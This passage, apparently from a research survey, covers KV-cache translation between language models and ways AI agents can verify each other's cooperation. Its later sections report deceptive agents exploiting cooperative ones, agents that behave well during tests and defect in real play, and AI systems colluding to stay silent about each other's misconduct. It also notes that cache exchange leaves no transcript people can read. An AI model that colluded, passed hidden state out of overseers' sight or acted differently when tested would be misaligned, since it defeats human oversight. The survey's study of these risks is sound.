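Further evidence comes from Jha and colleagues (2025), who translated text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content, from one model to another without paired examples. This can work only if both models arrange texts in similar patterns, just as a reader can solve the Welsh puzzle without a dictionary because both languages describe the same food chain. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (Kvedaras and Rasymas, 2026) cites this work as one reason to try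 a simple linear map first.

Later tests weakened the evidence for the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that common measures of similarity rise with network size. One reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers each allow 2,304, so the larger pair is more likely to score highly by chance.

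Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by measuring how much similarity remains when the data are shuffled. The apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items then largely disappeared. Networks still agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. For example, two networks might both place "wolf" and "fox" closest to "dog" but disagree about how close they are to it.

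In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend, so whether the overall arrangement converges remains open. Even a high similarity score would not show whether two agents can use each other's states, because an agent may need an exact date or address rather than a roughly similar one, so transferring the states is a more direct test.

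### Why one model's cache does not fit another

Most of the systems researchers tested in 2026 transfer a KV cache, the internal state that a model stores and reuses as it generates text. For each token, which is a word or part of a word, every attention layer stores lists of numbers called keys and values. The keys help determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and the values contain the information used to process those later tokens.

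Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values (called heads), and each key or value has 128 numbers. It therefore stores

36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 73,728

numbers per token, or about 147 kilobytes at two bytes per number.

Another model may split the same sentence into different tokens, so the entries do not line up. It may also have more layers, fewer attention heads or a different way of encoding each token's position.

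Some recent models store a different kind of state. Kimi-VL has 27 layers that each store a compressed list of 576 numbers per token. Kimi-Linear stores such lists in only 7 layers, and its other 20 layers each keep a fixed-size summary of the whole text, so a translator cannot produce this state one token at a time. Kvedaras and Rasymas looked at seven families of open models and found that, within a year, all except Meta's had moved away from the plain KV cache in their newest model.

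Even caches of the same shape may be incompatible. Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, exchanged caches between Qwen3 models that differed in size but stored caches of identical shape. The test consisted of multiple-choice science questions, mostly with four options:

| Model that answers | Source of the replacement cache | Score with its own cache | Score with the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
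| **Qwen3-4B** | Qwen3-8B | 87.0 | 83.5 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | Qwen3-4B | 91.2 | 39.2 |
| **Qwen3-0.6B** | Qwen3-1.7B | 52.7 | 24.4 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B** | Qwen3-0.6B | 73.9 | 23.7 |

The first row supports the idea of natural similarity, since the smaller model could use the larger one's cache without a translator. But the reverse exchange worked badly, and the two smallest models fell to about the level of guessing, even though the same company made all four models.

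Blending worked better than replacement. When Qwen3-4B used a weighted average of both caches, it scored up to 91.7, compared with 90.2 when Qwen3-8B sent it a one-sentence hint in text. When the smaller model helped the larger one, text scored slightly higher than blending, 92.0 against 91.7. The blending scores are slightly inflated because they use the best of nine weightings, chosen on the test itself.

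### How one translator works

If the caches do not fit, researchers can train a translator between them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, built one that works as follows:

1. The sender reads the question and stores its KV cache, without writing anything.
2. The translator removes the sender's position marks. The models rotate each key by an amount that depends on the token's place in the text, and the translator reverses this rotation.
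3. It pairs layers at similar relative depths. If the sender had 28 layers and the receiver 36, the receiver's layer 18 would take its input from the sender's layer 14.
4. For each head in each receiver layer, one small neural network converts the keys and another converts the values. A learned weight between 0 and 1 then scales the result.
5. The translator adds the receiver's own position marks and gives the receiver the new cache, which the receiver uses as it writes its answer.

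For a receiver with 36 layers and 8 heads per layer, step 4 uses 36 × 8 × 2 = 576 small networks. Chen and colleagues train only these networks and their weights and leave both language models unchanged.

The translator trains in two stages. In the first, which lasts 30,000 steps, both models read the same conversations from OpenHermes, a public collection, and the translator learns to turn the sender's cache into the one the receiver produced for the same text. In the second, which lasts 2,000 steps, the translator learns to produce caches that make the receiver likely to generate worked solutions to maths and science problems. The receiver wrote these solutions beforehand, with access to the correct answers. During this stage, the receiver sees the question in about half of the cases.

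### When both models see the question

Chen and colleagues first gave the question to both models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when Qwen3-8B helped Qwen3-4B:

| Test | Receiver alone | With text from the sender | With a translated cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| **School maths** | 82.4 | 89.4 | 91.8 |
| **Harder maths** | 44.2 | 63.2 | 83.4 |
| **General knowledge** | 65.0 | 79.4 | 77.9 |
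| **Medicine** | 47.7 | 66.5 | 66.3 |

With the cache, the sender also didn't have to write roughly a thousand tokens, which cut the estimated computation to less than a quarter. Across six pairs of Qwen3 models, the cache did better than text on every test that resembled the training problems, but text did better on general knowledge for all six pairs and on medicine for five.

The accuracy gains do not show that the sender communicated anything useful. Text sent by Mistral-7B lowered Qwen3-4B's score in school maths from 82.4 to 72.3, but Mistral's translated cache raised the score to 90.4. Mistral had read only the question, which Qwen also had, so the improvement may have come from the translator's training on similar problems.

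A receiver that has the question may need very little of the cache. When Chen and colleagues used two copies of Qwen3-4B and kept 10 of the cache's 288 parts, the receiver scored 88.3 on school maths, compared with 91.7 with the whole cache. Without the question, its accuracy remained low even with 150 parts.

A better test is to give the receiver a message that the sender produced for a different question. If the message's content matters, accuracy should fall. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, ran this test on Cache-to-Cache, a translator from 2025, and on LatentMAS, which passes caches between copies of one model. Over five comparisons, the wrong message lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points. In one of them, Cache-to-Cache raised the receiver's accuracy by 15.4 points with the right message and by 15.0 points with the wrong one.

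Wu and colleagues then designed a translator whose messages do matter. The sender drafts an answer and passes on the part of its cache formed while drafting, which the receiver uses as a separate memory. During training, the receiver first learns to reproduce text from the sender's cache, then to answer questions, and finally to avoid being misled by mismatched messages.

When Qwen3-8B sent its cache to the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smaller model scored 78.0 on general knowledge. It scored 72.1 when it received the same draft as text, 37.5 with no message and 36.4 with a message about another question. The cache beat text in 33 of 35 combinations of models and tests, by an average of 5.9 points. So a cache can convey more than the text the sender wrote, at least after training for that purpose.

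### When the receiver needs the message

If both models have the question, the receiver can often find the answer without help. In the maze and in many real tasks, each agent has information that the other lacks. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, isolated this case by inventing facts such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The sender saw four of these, and the receiver had to pick which of the four names went with a given word. The table shows how often it was right:

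| System | Models | With the right message | With a message from another example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LatentMAS** | Copies of Qwen3-8B | 100% | 11% |
| **KVComm** | Copies of Qwen3-8B, 11 of 36 layers sent | 32% | 23% |
| **Cache-to-Cache** | Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 23% | 23% |

With LatentMAS, a message from the wrong example pushed the score below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because the receiver usually gave the answer that fitted that other example. The receiver was therefore using the message. Cache-to-Cache, the only one of the three systems that connected different models, conveyed no detectable information about the facts. The test was hard for Cache-to-Cache, which was designed for models that read the same input.

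Cheng and colleagues also put the facts into the receiver's prompt as ordinary text, and the receiver answered at least 99.6 per cent of questions correctly. They did this to check that the task was solvable, not to compare text with caches, but a sender that copied the four lines into a message would have given the receiver the same information.

Chen and colleagues' translator conveyed information between different models. When only Qwen3-8B saw the science questions, Qwen3-4B answered 93.6 per cent of them correctly with a translated cache and 23.7 per cent with text that Qwen3-8B wrote. Qwen3-4B evidently could not recover the answers from that text. Copying the question into the message would have been a much stronger baseline, since Qwen3-4B scored 89.2 per cent with the question alone.

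In another of their tests, two senders each held one of the two documents needed to answer a question. The receiver gave exactly the right answer 56 per cent of the time with translated caches, but 24 per cent when it received the documents as text. A receiver given the question and all the documents in a single prompt scored 36 per cent, so the caches' advantage cannot come from supplying missing facts. Chen and colleagues suggest that the way a model represents evidence matters. The translator had also trained on more than 20,000 examples of this task, which may explain much of the difference.

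Wu and colleagues divided the evidence between two models and got mixed results. Sending internal states beat sending text in all 14 combinations, by 6.4 points on average, but the text contained the sender's draft answer rather than its evidence. On one test, the receiver scored 32.3 alone, 42.5 with a strong sender and 21.9 with a weak one.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the widest comparison between model families in *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*. Their translator, XKV, condenses both models' caches into a small shared memory, then uses it to update each position in the receiver's cache. They tested all nine ordered pairs of a Qwen, a Gemma and a Llama model, including each model with itself, on five sets of questions whose evidence was divided between the two models. XKV averaged 52.4, compared with 48.9 for text, and was 6.8 times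 faster. Text scored higher on one of the five sets, and the two methods tied at 43.0 when Qwen sent to Gemma.

Translating a cache can also lose exact details. Kvedaras and Rasymas hid a six-digit access code in a long text, translated Kimi-VL's cache for Kimi-Linear, and asked Kimi-Linear for the code. It got about 60 per cent of the digits right but gave the complete code in only 9 of 100 cases. When the translator also inferred which tokens Kimi-VL had read and passed them on, Kimi-Linear gave the complete code in 99 cases. The tokens are the text itself in numerical form, so the translated cache was reliable here only when the text came with it.

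### The cost of a message

Translated caches save time because the sender does not have to write a message and the receiver does not have to read one. Kvedaras and Rasymas translated the cache of a 64,000-token conversation from Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.8-27B. The second model began its answer after 0.3 seconds, compared with 14.9 seconds when it read the conversation as text, and the answers were of about the same quality.

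But caches are far larger than text. Chen and colleagues estimate that each of their messages takes 27 to 30 megabytes as a cache and 3 to 4 kilobytes as text. The cache for the long conversation was 4.2 gigabytes, which crossed a fast link between two processors in less than a tenth of a second. Over a one-gigabit network connection, the transfer would take about 34 seconds, longer than the receiving model would need to read the text again. Exchanging caches therefore makes most sense for models in the same data centre.

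### Ninety translators or twenty maps

A translator works in one direction between two models, so engineers would need 10 × 9 = 90 translators for ten models to send each other caches. An eleventh model would require 20 more.

*Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment* (2026) describes a way to use fewer maps by connecting models through a shared space. Each model has one map into this space and one out, so ten models need 20 maps and an eleventh needs only two more. Fixed protocols such as A2A save work in the same way, by giving all agents one format.

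In *Vision Wormhole*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the fact that models that accept images can already read lists of numbers from an image encoder. They train a separate encoder and decoder for each model, then give every model the same texts and fit simple maps between each model's messages and those of a reference model. Teams of models that worked on the same questions scored 6.0 points higher on average with this channel than with text, and ran 1.69 times as fast. In a separate test with weaker supervision, a team of Gemma and Qwen models did better with text on six of nine tasks.

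A shared space has to suit every model, so it may discard distinctions that matter to only one pair. In *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) compared a shared space with their own direct translator for passing internal states from Llama to Gemma. Gemma answered 14.0 per cent of questions correctly through the shared space, 43.3 per cent through the direct translator and 43.4 per cent when it read the text itself.

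This probably exaggerates the loss. Lee and colleagues trained the rival system themselves, and it scored zero even when Llama was both sender and receiver. That suggests a problem with this particular setup, since a shared space should be able to return a model's own state in usable form. Some loss still seems likely, because a simpler direct translator scored 32.8 from Llama to Gemma, also well above the shared space.

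### More prior agreement than text requires

Separately trained models are similar enough that small networks, and sometimes linear maps, can translate one model's states into another's. But one model can rarely use another's states without training, and a translator may improve scores without conveying any information about the question.

Two agents that meet for the first time can exchange text if they know a common language. To exchange caches, they need a translator that was trained before they met. Training it requires running both models on the same texts, with access to read the internal state of one and write to that of the other. A company that offers its model only through a text interface would have to provide this access. The two car makers who would not share their software could not use this method. If either model changes, its translators may need retraining.

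The 2025 embedding result suggests that engineers may eventually not need paired examples, one of these requirements, though they would still need many samples of each model's internal states. For now, caches work best between copies of the same model, which have the most in common.

People also cannot read a cache the way they read a message. If a travel agent program asks in text for "a flight to New York", its owner can see that the request does not name an airport. Qwen3-8B's cache for the same request, assuming it is five tokens long, holds about 370,000 numbers. Cheng and colleagues point out that exchanging caches leaves no transcript that people can read directly.

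A cache may also transfer a model's tendencies along with information. In Kvedaras and Rasymas's test with the hidden access code, Qwen3.5 never refused to give the code when it had read the text itself. When it used a translated cache from Qwen3.8, it refused in 6 of 100 cases because it treated the code as sensitive. Qwen3.8 sometimes refused for the same reason, so its caution seems to have passed to Qwen3.5 through the cache.

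## Can cooperation be verified when the other agent's code cannot be read?

FairBot cooperates once it has proved that its partner will, but it can rarely prove this about a large neural network. The network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, and Alice could have all of Bob's weights without being able to predict what he will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls such weights incomprehensible to other agents and points out that different weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, swapping two units within a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network does, so a check for identical copies would fail to match the two versions.

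Disclosure also doesn't guarantee that Bob will run the network he disclosed. Alice needs to know both what that network will do and that it will choose Bob's action. Most proposals address only one of these problems.

### Cooperating on a similarity score

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) give each agent a single number that measures how different the two agents are. A trusted mediator might calculate this number. Each agent cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than its own threshold.

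In the main example, the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. The game is the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each agent a payoff of 3 and mutual defection gives each a payoff of 1. If both thresholds are 1, the gap is 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both agents always cooperate.

Suppose Alice lowers her threshold to 0.8 in order to defect more often. The gap is now 0.2. She cooperates if 0.2 plus her noise is at most 0.8, which happens 60 per cent of the time. Bob cooperates if 0.2 plus his noise is at most 1, which happens 80 per cent of the time. Her average payoff is

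1 + 3 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 2.8,

which is less than the 3 she had before. Lowering the threshold reduces her own cooperation twice as fast as Bob's, so the method deters her only if his cooperation is worth at least twice what hers costs. Here it is worth three times as much.

The designers still have to agree on a threshold. If both choose 0.5, each agent cooperates half the time and gets a payoff of 2, and neither designer gains by changing only their own threshold.

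Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a suitable signal can sustain every outcome that full access to the other agent's code can, even if the signal can only be 0 or 1. In their construction, the signal is 0 only if both agents use exactly the prescribed policies. The agents no longer have to read each other's code, but whoever calculates the signal has to recognise both policies.

They also proved that in symmetric games like this one, the best equilibrium gives both agents the same payoff if the signal meets three conditions. It must treat the agents alike, be lowest when the agents are copies of each other, and allow an agent to appear as different as possible whatever action it takes. This result rules out very unequal deals, which programs that read each other's code can enforce.

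### Why dissimilar agents do badly

A measure of difference may pick up features unrelated to willingness to cooperate. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a threshold of 1, but their different architectures add 0.6 to the measured difference. Each then cooperates only 40 per cent of the time, and their payoffs average 1.8. If the architectures added 1 or more, both would always defect.

They could allow for this by raising both thresholds to 1.6. But a third agent, Carol, with the same architecture as Alice, could then exploit her. If Carol uses a threshold of 1, the gap is 0.6, so Alice always cooperates while Carol cooperates 40 per cent of the time. Carol averages 3.6 and Alice 1.2. If agents tolerate harmless differences up to a given size, an exploiter can differ by the same amount to its own advantage.

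One remedy is to compare the agents' actions. Oesterheld and colleagues did this when they trained neural networks in a more complex version of the game, where mutual cooperation scores −1 and mutual defection −5. The signal measured how far apart the networks' actions were on sample inputs. In all 26 runs without preparation, the networks ended at or near mutual defection. After the researchers prepared each network by training it with copies of itself and with randomly generated opponents, 26 of 28 pairs reached partial cooperation, and the average score over all runs was −2.77. The researchers warn that learning to tell copies from random opponents may not prepare a network for an opponent trained to exploit it.

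Language models can also respond to similarity scores that contain no information. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a score between 0 and 100 per cent before a Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at 0 and always cooperated at 100, switching fully to cooperation between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80, its highest rate, and never at 100.

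The researchers then told five of the models where the score came from, which in some cases was a die roll or coin toss. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised these scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100. Anyone who can supply a high score could therefore exploit some of these models.

Models also tend to overestimate how similar they are. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the models' answers differed so much that similarity scores calculated from their agreement led them to defect almost every time. Pairs averaged a payoff of 1.02, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2. When the models instead rated their similarity by reading each other's answers and explanations, they cooperated more and averaged 1.62, but these ratings were weaker grounds for cooperating.

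### Letting a readable program choose the action

An agent can avoid the problem of unreadable weights by writing a short program to act for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read such programs. They collected 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and had models predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84 per cent when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

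The researchers then had copies of Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. A match had ten stages of ten rounds each. Before each new stage, an agent could read its opponent's previous program, and the new programs also received each other's code as input. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive whenever it helped.

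The deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones to some degree but did not do much better than their opponents overall. In a simulated population where successful types spread, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma, depending on the starting mix. In a coin-collecting game on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers always took over.

These results are encouraging, but reading code may not explain all of the cooperation. The programs used their opponent's code most in the first stage, and later relied more on what had happened in earlier rounds. One model wrote every program, so the experiment does not show how well different models would read each other's code.

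### Strategies written in prose

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, replaced programs with short documents in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally or keeps them all. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Receiving v units is worth ln(1 + v) points, so half the money is worth 3.43 points and all of it 4.11. Nine strategies played each other and themselves in both roles. These are five of the results:

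| Strategy | Rule | Total points |
|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | Share only if the other would share with this strategy | 59.06 |
| **Cooperation coalition** | Share with cooperators, except those that are too generous | 59.01 |
| **Chivalry** | Treat the other as it would treat someone who always shares | 57.65 |
| **Generous** | Always share | 48.08 |
| **Selfish** | Always take | 40.43 |

Different models read the documents nearly the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with it on 78. But the documents stated their rules openly, and the tournament banned secret signals between strategies. The game also guaranteed that the strategy shown was the one that ran, because the model that read it also carried it out.

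Each Mirror shares if the other does, so two Mirrors could both share or both take without breaking their rules. They cooperated only because the reader happened to choose sharing, whereas two FairBots cooperate because Löb's theorem guarantees the proof they need.

### What a proof provides that judgement does not

A reader with a low error rate can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose Alice cooperates whenever a reader predicts that Bob will. Let r be the chance that it recognises Bob when he cooperates, and e the chance that it mistakes him for a cooperator when he defects. Bob averages 3r by cooperating and 1 + 3e by defecting, so he should cooperate if

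r − e > 1/3.

If the reader is right 97 per cent of the time in both cases, he gets 2.91 by cooperating and 1.09 by defecting.

But Bob's designer can look for the reader's mistakes. If the designer writes 1,000 programs that defect and tries them on a copy of the reader, about 30 will pass. Bob can submit one of these and get 4 if the reader makes the same mistake again. FairBot does not have this weakness, because it relies on proof.

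In exchange, a reader can handle paraphrases, several languages and code too complicated for a proof. Glass points out that this makes it important for a cooperative strategy to be easy to understand. In the dictator game, a player that loses one share to a misreading loses about as much as it would by giving away five.

### When a signal leaves room to cheat

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which checking a partner does not help. In its model, two players each choose a program from a finite list that both know, and every program eventually stops. Each program receives a signal about the other, which assigns a probability to every program on the list.

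A player has an undetectable deviation if it can change its program's action without changing the signal the program produces. This must be possible for any program it might submit, any action it might want and any signal it might receive. If both players can do this, the equilibria in which neither randomises have the same outcomes as in the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. Bob's program can respond only to the signal, so if Alice switches to defecting without changing her signal, he still cooperates and she gets 4.

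Duclaux and colleagues apply this to tests that observe only an agent's behaviour. If Alice can tell a test from the real game, she can cooperate in every test and then defect. A similarity score based on test questions has the same weakness, because a designer could train an agent to answer like its partner and still defect.

They also studied programs that can read each other's code fully. Their proof system is Peano arithmetic plus an axiom about the names of the two actions, and they checked the results with the proof checker Lean. In one result, FairBot plays a more trusting counterpart that defects only if it can prove that the other will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns either program into the other. The proof system works the same way for both names, so the swap keeps every proof valid and the same length. The programs must therefore take opposite actions.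 FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and gets 4, while the more trusting program cooperates and gets 0.

Duclaux and colleagues ran simulations with eight programs, varying the share of uncertainty about the partner's program that the signal removed. Each program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to its partner being one it would cooperate with under full transparency. When the required probability was 0.8, a signal based on behaviour that removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty led only to mutual defection. At 48 per cent, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. When the programs required certainty, only full transparency was enough.

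The thresholds depend on this list of programs and on an assumption about proofs whose length is unknown. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appeared at high transparency, but without a single threshold. A program that accepts a probability of 0.8 is no longer safe from exploitation, because its actual partner may be among the remaining 0.2.

Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned about collusion. If developers use two AI systems to report each other's misconduct, the systems can cooperate by both staying silent. The transparency that helps agents cooperate could therefore also help them defeat human oversight.

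### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Alice can also cooperate safely without seeing how Bob works if something else gives him a reason to cooperate. Suppose they play repeatedly, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one, so they expect to play five rounds in total. If Alice cooperates until Bob defects and then always defects, Bob expects 5 × 3 = 15 points from cooperating and 4 + 4 × 1 = 8 from defecting from the start. A reputation system can have a similar effect when partners change, because later partners can see what Bob did.

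A mediator offers to choose an agent's action for it, according to a public plan. The plan could be to cooperate for both agents if both accept, and to defect for an agent that accepts alone. Accepting is then never worse for Alice than refusing, whatever Bob does. A contract could instead make a lone defector pay its partner 2 points. The defector would end up with 2 points, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, and the cooperator would also get 2, more than the 1 from mutual defection. The payment works like a fine for breaking a public commitment, except that it goes to the partner.

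*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these mechanisms using six language-model agents and four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population in which higher-scoring models became more common.

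| Mechanism | What Alice relies on | Average with all models | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repetition** | Meeting the same partner again | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | Accurate records and lasting identities | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| **Reputation, with earlier partners' records** | The same, for more agents | 0.23 | Not calculated |
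| **Mediation** | A mediator that follows its plan | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | Someone who can enforce payment | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, rational agents could sustain full cooperation under any of these mechanisms, so the differences come from how the models used them. Reputation did worst, and giving the models more history made it less effective. The models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

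The high scores after selection are good evidence that defecting was not advantageous among these six agents. They do not show that the mechanisms would withstand an agent built to exploit them, for example by proposing a misleading contract. Tewolde and colleagues leave that question to future work.

In a rough comparison by Kundu and colleagues, similarity scores from tests of moral reasoning or personality recovered about 72 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation, slightly more than mediation did. But the two studies tested different models, and an agent can fake its answers to a personality test more easily than it can avoid an enforced payment.

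### Proving which program ran

Attestation uses special hardware to show Alice that Bob is running the program he disclosed. When Bob's program starts in a protected part of his processor, the processor calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the program. Alice sends a new random number, and the processor signs the number and the hash with a secret key. She checks the signature and compares the hash with the hash of the program she examined. The random number prevents Bob from reusing an old signed response.

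A cryptographic proof of execution can also show that a particular program produced an output, without special hardware. Bob first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes his program without revealing it. He later sends Alice an output and a proof that the committed program produced it from a stated input. She can check the proof quickly, and in some systems she can do so without learning anything about the weights. Producing the proof takes Bob much more computation than running the program.

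Neither attestation nor a cryptographic proof shows what the program will do next. If the program is a large neural network, Alice may know exactly which network is running without knowing whether it will cooperate. Attestation also relies on the manufacturer and on tamper-resistant hardware, while a cryptographic proof relies on mathematical assumptions.

Bob may also be able to cheat outside the program. The program could output "cooperate" while other software sends "defect" to the game. He could also feed the program false inputs or control its random numbers. If it cooperates 90 per cent of the time, he could keep running it until it defects, which would take about ten runs on average, and then supply a valid proof of the run in which it defected. The agents can prevent this last trick by generating the random numbers jointly.

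These methods are more useful when the program is short enough to analyse. Alice and Bob could use an attested mediator that cooperates for both if both accept its offer. They would need to understand only the mediator's few lines of code, not each other's networks. But the mediator has to control both agents' moves, which is fairly easy to arrange for an online payment and much harder for two cars at a junction.

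### Testing a check against an exploiter

To show that a weaker check supports cooperation, researchers would have to test it against agents trained to defeat it. These agents should have a copy of the check and many attempts at beating it, and they should be rewarded for their payoff in the real game. They should not be able to tell a test from real play, or they could cooperate during tests and defect in real play.

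The standard for the Prisoner's Dilemma is then r − e > 1/3, where e is the success rate of the best exploiter rather than the average one. If the check recognises honest partners 90 per cent of the time, cooperation is worthwhile as long as the best exploiter fools the check less than about 57 per cent of the time. Alice would probably want a much lower rate, because she gets 0 each time she is exploited. If 300 independent attempts to fool the check all failed, researchers could be 95 per cent confident that the success rate was below 1 per cent, but only for attempts of that kind.

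Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's deceptive agents come closest to such a test, though one model played both sides and the researchers did not train it to exploit anyone. A fuller test would use exploiters built from several models and honest partners with unfamiliar architectures and writing styles. It needs the honest partners because a check that rejects every unfamiliar agent would stop all exploiters but also prevent any cooperation.
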